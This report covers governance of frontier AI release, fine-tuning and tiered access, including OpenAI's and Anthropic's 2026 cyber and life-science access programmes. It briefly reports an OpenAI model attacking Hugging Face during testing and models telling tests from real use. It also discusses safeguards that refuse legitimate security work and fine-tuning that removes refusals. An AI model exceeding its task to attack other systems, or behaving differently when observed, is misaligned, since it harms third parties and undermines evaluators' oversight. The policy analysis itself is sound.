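# Governing fine-tuning, tiered access and the release of evaluation results for frontier AI models

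## What is being governed and how a safeguard becomes a rule

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities would also help a person break into a network or make a biological weapon. Governing these models means deciding who may retrain them, who may use their riskier capabilities, and who may learn what tests of those capabilities found. Developers still make most of these decisions themselves, under a growing number of laws.

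### The model and its safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Together they make up the model, and anyone who has the file can copy it like any other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

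Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the original training covered poorly. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards, which is why the right to do it needs governing. Some developers offer hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training on its own servers. The customer may never receive the weights.

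Developers usually combine two kinds of safeguard against misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights. They also run a misuse classifier, a separate AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks or diverts those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier runs on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. It also makes tiered access easy to arrange, because a developer can serve the same weights to everyone and relax the classifier for trusted users.

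To learn which capabilities need such treatment, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, the model might try to break into practice networks. In biology, testers may compare a model's answers with experts' answers, or measure how much further novices get with the model than without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes both methods.

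### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six levels of release, from a system that nobody outside the company can access to one whose every component is public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) later rejected the choice between open and closed models, which public argument tends to focus on, as a false dichotomy. For governance, the useful question about each option is how much control the developer keeps after release.

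| Release option | Who can reach the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Potentially everything | Everything, including further training |
| Vetted users of a hosted model | Approved people and organisations | Activity on each account, though not whether users share it | Each user's permissions, the safeguards, the whole service |
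| Public service | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, mostly by automated means | Safeguards for all users at once, and single accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who bring their own data | The data, the retrained model and its later use | Rules on data, the retrained models, the service |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | Very little | Future versions only |

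A model can pose risks even when it is only used internally. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task in testing. OpenAI then paused some of its internal work and, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

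The biggest change in the table comes in the last row, where users can download the model. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anybody will adopt it. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does little to stop a determined user who has kept a copy. Size is another obstacle, because ordinary computers cannot run the largest models, but users can rent hardware that can.

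A developer could give downloads only to people it has vetted. Solaiman considered this unreliable, though better than nothing, because recipients can pass the file on without the developer seeing. A plan to release a model in stages can fail in the same way. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

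That plan was a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems between them. In the best-known early case, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. With hosted models, developers more often give a few users access to the same model before offering it to many. A developer can halt or reverse the staged release of a hosted model, but after releasing weights it can only decline to take the next step.

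*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory behind hosted release. Shevlane argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without possessing the information. A developer can therefore let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file. Withholding only part of the information works less well. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction.

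Structured access in Shevlane's sense needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by retraining or rebuilding the model. This is the basic reason why rules about fine-tuning and rules about access belong together. As a technique, structured access does not specify who should operate it. Shevlane allowed that governments might regulate access decisions or that developers might hand them to somebody else.

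A single scale from closed to open hides some differences in access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access by which aspect of the model a developer shares, how, and with which group. A government institute, for example, might inspect the weights of a model that the public can use only through a chat window. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) turns this into a grid, with user groups down the side and styles of access along the top, and proposes that developers justify each cell with evidence. It found developers' access decisions at the time ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's policy, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define what made a party trusted.

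### Test, threshold, control, check

A safeguard is a piece of engineering. It becomes a rule when somebody has to use it under stated conditions. This takes a test, a threshold, a required control, and someone to check compliance and enforce the rule.

Companies first wrote these steps down in safety frameworks, which are public policies that link capability thresholds to required safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

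The test comes first and is probably the weakest of the four. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because testers gave it too little time or poor tools, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues add that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

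A capability threshold turns the result into a decision. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives help equivalent to what public resources offer, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Because the tiers are defined in words, somebody has to judge whether a score on a set of practice tasks meets one of these descriptions.

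Each threshold calls for particular controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company promises misuse classifiers, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, security against theft of the weights, and exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, which create a separate tier of access.

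The last step is the check. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. All three bodies are part of the company. Anthropic itself writes that it would likely be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

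OpenAI went through the whole sequence with its model Astra in about a month, in August and September 2026. Early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" cyber threshold, the highest in a framework that it had written itself, and it paused internal work on the model until it had tighter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI therefore reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group, which included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Everyone else was to get a version with safeguards, which OpenAI warned might block some legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The general release followed on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

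### What gives a rule its force

Four instruments enforce safeguards, and they bind different people. A safety framework binds the developer that wrote it, mainly through reputation, and the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in under three years. In the February 2026 version, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that a developer who pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund prefer candour about this to a promise the company would not keep, but they expect the change to make deployment of unacceptably risky models more likely. They also report Anthropic's admission that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

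A contract binds the user. It may be a public service's terms of use, an agreement with a vetted organisation, or the licence attached to downloadable weights. The developer of a hosted model can enforce it by closing the user's account, but once the weights have been downloaded, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and go to court.

A statute binds developers whether or not they have promised anything. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds, but it leaves much of the framework's content to them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further and calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has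 not yet reached.

An export control is a government restriction on sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. A government can apply one quickly, sometimes to a single company, without waiting for a new AI statute. It is most useful while the developer still controls the weights, because a file already on computers around the world is very hard to recall.

### One model through the four steps

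Heron is an invented model whose developer tests it on 100 hacking tasks. If Heron solves 50 or more, the threshold the developer has set, the company's published framework requires a strict misuse classifier on the public service, with exemptions only for vetted security teams. The framework also requires the company to limit hosted fine-tuning to those teams and keep the weights on its own servers. An internal committee signs off the result, and a regulator holds the company to the framework.

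The testers give Heron little time and few tools, and it solves 35 tasks, below the threshold of 50. The developer therefore opens it to the public with a light classifier and sells fine-tuning to any customer. The committee compares the score with the threshold correctly, and the regulator correctly confirms that the company followed its framework. Heron is still in the wrong tier, because the limited testing produced a score that was too low.

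How long the mistake lasts depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer discloses only that Heron fell below the threshold in the system card, the report that accompanies a release, outsiders can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was inadequate. If the developer also includes the time limit, the tools and the scores by type of task, an independent tester might repeat the exercise with better tools and get 62. Those details would also show an attacker what Heron is good at, and this information hazard is a reason to withhold some of them.

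Once the developer learns of the 62, it can tighten the classifier, limit the hacking capability to vetted users, and withdraw versions that customers have already fine-tuned, but it cannot undo harm from the intervening weeks. It can still put Heron in the right tier, but only if it also restricts fine-tuning, because customers who are free to retrain the model could remove the refusals that separate the public tier from the vetted one.

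If the developer had published Heron's weights on the basis of the 35, it could not have corrected the access tier afterwards. The security team and the intruder would both have the weights, and either could retrain the model or run it without the classifier. The developer would also have needed to test what Heron can do after a stranger modifies it, but the original test measured only what it does as delivered. Bengio and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to run tests beyond those usual for closed models, and Kembery and Reed urge particular caution when a developer could not revoke access.

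### Where people part

Four positions follow from this, and some people hold more than one. The first is that developers should decide who gets access, opening riskier capabilities to users whose identity and purpose they have verified. The second is that governments should control release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead of developers. The third is that anyone should be able to download and modify capable models. People who defend open weights hold this view partly because they consider control by a few rich companies dangerous in itself. The fourth is that developers should publish their evaluation results so that other people can judge their decisions, though critics would withhold whatever might help an attacker.

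Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for how much freedom. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact. One is whether providers can detect harmful fine-tuning on their own services. If they cannot, hosted fine-tuning belongs in a much narrower access tier than a public service. Another is whether safeguards survive fine-tuning once a model's weights are public. The better they resist tampering, the weaker the case against open release.

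OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can help defenders more than attackers. That possibility accounts for much of the appeal of restricted access, whether a company or a government runs the tiers. How well outsiders can check what developers report depends heavily on what developers let them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal background information to full access to its internals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four outside organisations that would begin assessing the company's safeguards and monitoring.

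## The case for developers granting access to verified users

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. After installing a patch, a company may want a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to confirm that the flaw is gone. An intruder would want the same exploit to attack companies that haven't installed the patch. The text that a misuse classifier scans rarely shows who owns the target system or whether the owner agreed to a test.

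A developer that answers everyone's cybersecurity requests helps attackers, but refusing everyone leaves defenders without a tool that some attackers can still get by downloading a slightly less capable open-weight model, stealing a stronger one or building their own. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company expected many others to have models with hacking ability similar to its own within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

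Verification supplies some of the missing context. If a developer knows that a request comes from a hospital's security team, and the team has signed an assurance that it will test only its own systems, the developer can answer a request it would refuse from a stranger. The developer also runs the service, so it can monitor approved accounts and withdraw approvals it gave by mistake. A regulator could write the rules, but someone would still have to read the logs and close the accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators run the tiers, yet the powers it lists as useful (limiting the rate of use, spotting unusual activity, investigating abuse and retiring a model) are all things a model's host does.

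OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concedes that OpenAI may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when customers reach a model through another company's platform.

### Choosing which defenders get what

Differential access means shaping access so that defenders gain more from a capability than attackers do. This requires developers to do more than keep attackers out. Developers often restrict a capability based on the harm it could do, without considering which defenders could use it safely. Many defenders also lack the staff or money to use the tools already available to them. The 2025 differential access proposal therefore sets out three approaches, each suited to a different level of risk.

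Under Promote Access, the developer makes lower-risk capabilities widely available, possibly as open weights. It may also offer early access or financial help to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them. The drawback is weak oversight of how everyone else uses the capabilities.

The Manage Access approach is for medium-risk capabilities and some higher-risk ones. The developer checks who its customers are and gives different groups different permissions. This takes a lot of administration, which can slow down legitimate defenders. Badly drawn tiers can also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.

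Deny by Default applies to capabilities that would, for example, give a poorly resourced criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few selected defenders get access, and in the most extreme version only the developer and governments do. But a hostile state could steal the model or build its own, then attack defenders who have never worked with anything like it.

To choose among the three, a developer first rates the model's skill from 0 (no ability) to 6 (the ability of a well-resourced state), where 3 corresponds to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience. The developer rates each area of skill separately and uses the highest score. This score only approximates risk, which also depends on how cheaply attackers could adopt the model and how well their targets can respond. The developer should also allow for abilities customers might add by fine-tuning the model or connecting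 it to tools.

Next the developer sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and picks defenders who can serve it. Under the proposal, the developer judges defenders by their maturity, meaning how securely and competently they could use the model, and by how much damage a successful attack on them would cause. A maker of operating systems would rank high on both and might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A security start-up might be allowed to use the model to write a demonstration exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target. The ordinary safeguards would still apply to the general public.

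Choosing users this way makes hospitals, schools and water utilities look like poor candidates for a powerful model, because many can't afford even basic security tools. Yet a successful attack on them would do great harm. The proposal would reach them mostly through their software suppliers and security contractors. In one of its example schemes, the operator of a very capable model gives almost nobody direct access and instead runs simulated attacks for other organisations as a service.

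### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed propose recording such decisions in a grid called the Access Assessment Matrix. Their example has a row for each of four user groups: governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The four columns are types of access: a chat interface, an API (which lets a customer's own software query the model), hosted fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. Each cell records whether there is strong evidence that this access would be safe and highly beneficial, a need for more research, or evidence that the risks outweigh the benefits.

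The developer can't fill the grid with a single round of testing, because each kind of access needs its own test. The developer also has to estimate how much skill, time and money each group of users has, and revise the estimate as techniques spread. When there is little evidence, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period on a closely monitored API.

The grid is part of what they call a Responsible Access Policy, in which a developer commits in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing each kind of access. They want developers to commit early because opening access brings in paying customers, even when it also helps malicious users. They also warn that if a company publishes a policy but runs it badly, the policy could reduce support for legislation without making access any safer.

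The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic built in 2026 don't fit the example grid very well, because members of different tiers mostly use the same chat window or API and the tiers differ in how much the safeguards block. Applying the grid to them would require splitting the first two columns by strength of safeguard.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers. Users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

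Developers train special models for verified users because relaxing a classifier doesn't affect the refusals that a model learned in training. In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red offered the newly trained GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference for this kind of work, and nearly all of the increase came with the retrained model.

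OpenAI chose the requests, and the test measured whether they were answered, not how well. On a separate test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed this to shorter, less detailed reports. The general model may therefore suit many defenders better. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

OpenAI controls access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. From September, it also required individual members to use hardware security keys. These rules protect against the theft of approved accounts, a risk that grows with the number of people approved.

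By the end of November, the terms had become more complicated. According to OpenAI, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only within an organisation that already has Red approval. Reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra require Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval on top of Red. The same identity check therefore gives defenders less access as models improve. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to businesses, apart from a few individuals who hold it as an exception.

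Even after approval, an organisation has to turn on the reduced refusals and may use them only for internal work. Buying a contract is not enough to secure access. Security firms that want to serve clients go through a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partner keeps access to the model and the client receives the partner's work.

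### Anthropic's path from Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a first group of about 50 selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. The group included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

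On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, to about 150 more organisations based in over 15 countries, including firms in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

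In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 or so partners made up at most about one in a thousand of these. Anthropic said general release had to wait for safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it in most cases. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was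 releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

The two announcements can be reconciled because Fable 5 did not give the public the abilities that had worried Anthropic. Its classifiers blocked requests broadly, and Penn acknowledged to Axios that the cautious launch settings would divert some legitimate security work to the weaker model.

Most users seem to have lost little from the split. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions triggered the fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, of the current models, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific computing tasks, and it attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. These averages don't show the burden on people who work on security or biology all day.

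After a US export control interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic looked for ways to give defenders the model's results without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued in August that most of the risk arises when a user can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only suggested patches has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and began working with other security firms to build the model into their products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

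On 6 October, Anthropic widened direct access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. The program had been free to professionals using Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. It now has three levels and includes Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each level permits.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may also need to provide a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Organisations must confirm that they meet basic account security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December.

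Red Team Access covers penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, and the development of exploits and attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users. They must confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and provide evidence of their work. For an established testing firm, one recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw is enough. A smaller firm without either can apply if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply a client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to complete reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

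Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each new applicant together with the US government. The applicant has to show what it needs to do that Red Team Access prevents, and running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. Glasswing members move into this tier without applying again, according to the October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

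All three tiers forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Cycode, a security company that joined the earlier programme, said that Anthropic likewise adjusts its classifiers' blocks on work with a clear defensive use, but keeps the blocks on activities such as writing ransomware in place for everybody.

### Access for the life sciences

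Approval for cyber work does not change the biology safeguards, so biology researchers need a separate route. In August, Anthropic was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable models and limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. It was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants.

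Anthropic also made the classifiers more precise. An update that month cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as open by invitation only, but researchers can now apply to it, and Anthropic lists approved life scientists among the users of Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower than its cyber programme. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before approving them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

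The argument for tiers is somewhat different in biology. A security team can use a better model to fix the flaw an attacker would have exploited. A laboratory may use one to develop a useful drug, but that drug usually won't protect anyone against a weapon made with the same model. The case for access in biology therefore depends more on the value of the research than on keeping up with attackers, which may be why both companies have moved more slowly there.

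### One request through the system

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that the bank's patch works. At Fable 5's June launch, the engineer first asks the model through an ordinary account. A classifier flags the request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The engineer gets some help, perhaps an explanation of the flaw and the patch, but Opus 4.8 is less capable and has its own cyber safeguards.

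In May, OpenAI published a demonstration of a very similar request in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either returned a warning or offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, it built a small vulnerable server, wrote the exploit and documented both. When the next request was to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 declined even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI thus limited the first level to work on the engineer's own machine and allowed work beyond it only at the second.

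Under Anthropic's October rules, the bank would apply once for the whole organisation. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is exploitable, so that tier should be enough for the engineer's request. The bank's testers would need Red Team Access to develop new exploits and use them to attack the bank's own network. An attack on the system that moves money between banks would fall under Specialized Access. An administrator would then have to assign the tier to the right staff. Anthropic warns approved users that a classifier may still block some permitted work by mistake.

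The request also leaves a record, because Anthropic keeps traffic to Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. The verification programme normally requires that a person can review whatever the automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support such review, so most customers there can't join. The record is itself a risk for the bank, because it may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run the automated checks on data held in the customer's infrastructure.

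Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the bank's access if the record shows activity that breaks Anthropic's policies. A classifier alone could not support that decision, because a single request looks much the same from an honest tester and a dishonest one, though a month of requests may look different.

### Narrow and broad distribution

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to hold opposite views on access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI was trying to get its tools to as many defenders as it could verify.

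Part of the contrast came from the models, since GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model that OpenAI already sold, whereas Mythos Preview was new and unreleased. OpenAI's programme was also more comparable to Anthropic's verification programme for Opus and Sonnet than to Glasswing. But the companies also chose differently. OpenAI began with many people and has since put its strongest models behind extra approvals, while Anthropic began with a few large organisations and has since let individuals in at the lowest tier. By December 2026 their arrangements were similar.

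| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting and checking flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Adults, organisations and governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised attacks, controlled research into new flaws | Businesses; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations |
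| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploits and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

A narrow start is easier to secure and can still help many people, because one fix by Microsoft or Apple reaches everybody who runs their software. But it leaves out independent researchers and small firms, which OpenAI's approach reached much sooner. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's policy memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argues that both programmes had gaps in the spring. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than technology firms, and the developers were choosing partners without the classified intelligence that would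 show where the threats were.

The memo also identifies cost as a barrier, because Mythos is about 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. A utility that passes every check may still be unable to afford to use it much. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to negotiate access agreements for such organisations, including agreements that cover cheaper models, and to help them use the tools. They propose this in addition to the developers' programmes, which they consider important first steps.

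### The objection to private gatekeepers

Under these arrangements, two companies largely decide who may use the best available tools to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Advantage in cybersecurity used to depend mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now it also depends on an AI company's approval. Axios pointed out that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous skills while keeping those skills away from criminals.

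The conflict of interest goes further than the price of access. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which has run on Mythos since August, and OpenAI sells security tools of its own. Both also decide which other security companies may build on their restricted models. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service and doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. There may be good safety reasons for the rule, but it also protects Anthropic from competition by the applicants.

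*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the problem of accountability. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects that each company improvises its own. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse remains for people "on the wrong side of the line". It adds that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. RUSI also worries about countries outside the United States, whose defenders depend on decisions by American companies and the American government.

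OpenAI wrote in April that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear and objective criteria for access, such as proof of identity, and said that it would automate decisions about who gets access over time. Automatic checks leave less room for lobbying and treat small companies like large ones.

The promise holds better in the programme's lower tiers than in its higher ones. OpenAI now also considers an applicant's intended use and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity check cannot establish that ability, which a large vendor will usually find easier to demonstrate than a lone researcher. OpenAI also describes access as limited, so some qualified applicants may presumably have to wait or go without.

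Anthropic responds mostly through the detail of its October rules. It publishes what evidence each kind of applicant needs, gives target times for two of the three tiers, and grants a lower tier while it considers a request for a higher one. Its listed reasons for refusing an organisation include doubts about who the applicant is, a legal environment in which a government could compel access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can learn a good deal about its chances from this, but the criteria still leave Anthropic wide discretion, and some depend on things the applicant cannot change, such as the country it operates in.

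An applicant that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps a firm that sent the wrong certificate but does little for one that thinks Anthropic misjudged it, because Anthropic also decides the second application. Anthropic also keeps the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Critics have proposed several remedies. Kembery and Reed would leave the decision to the developer but have it publish its procedure, define terms such as "trusted third party" precisely enough for outsiders to notice a breach, and state in advance what would cause it to revoke access. They hope that governments and researchers could then contest decisions openly, though they don't design an appeals process. RUSI asks for benchmarks and procedures shared across the industry, which it thinks would also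 help companies resist private pressure from governments. *MAIAM* goes furthest, proposing that an international standards body publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence required and the conditions of access, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical rules.

Impostors can use public criteria to work out what to forge. Anthropic limits this risk by asking for evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually rejecting screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. An outside reviewer for rejected applications would be a smaller change than a new regulator. The reviewer could hear complaints in confidence, and the developer would still run the accounts and the monitoring.

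## The case for government control over release

A developer deciding whether to release a model weighs its own revenue against harm that would mostly fall on other people. If someone uses the model to shut down a water utility, households lose their water, while the developer may lose only some customers and reputation. Supporters of requiring government approval before release expect a company in that position to accept more risk than the public would.

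Supporters of government control also object to companies judging their own test results. Anthropic's old safety framework, for example, gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends another month on testing may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. A rule that held both to the same test would remove much of that disadvantage, at least if they were in the same country.

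Governments also have intelligence that companies lack. An agency may know that a foreign state has already broken into a power company's network, and may be unable to tell the developer. The Trump administration gave a similar reason in June 2026 for wanting OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believed staging would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model.

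The intelligence argument supports government testing and a government say in who gets a model early more clearly than it supports a veto. If an agency can share what it knows, the developer can act on it. The government needs a veto only when it can't share the information, or when the developer wants to release the model despite the warning.

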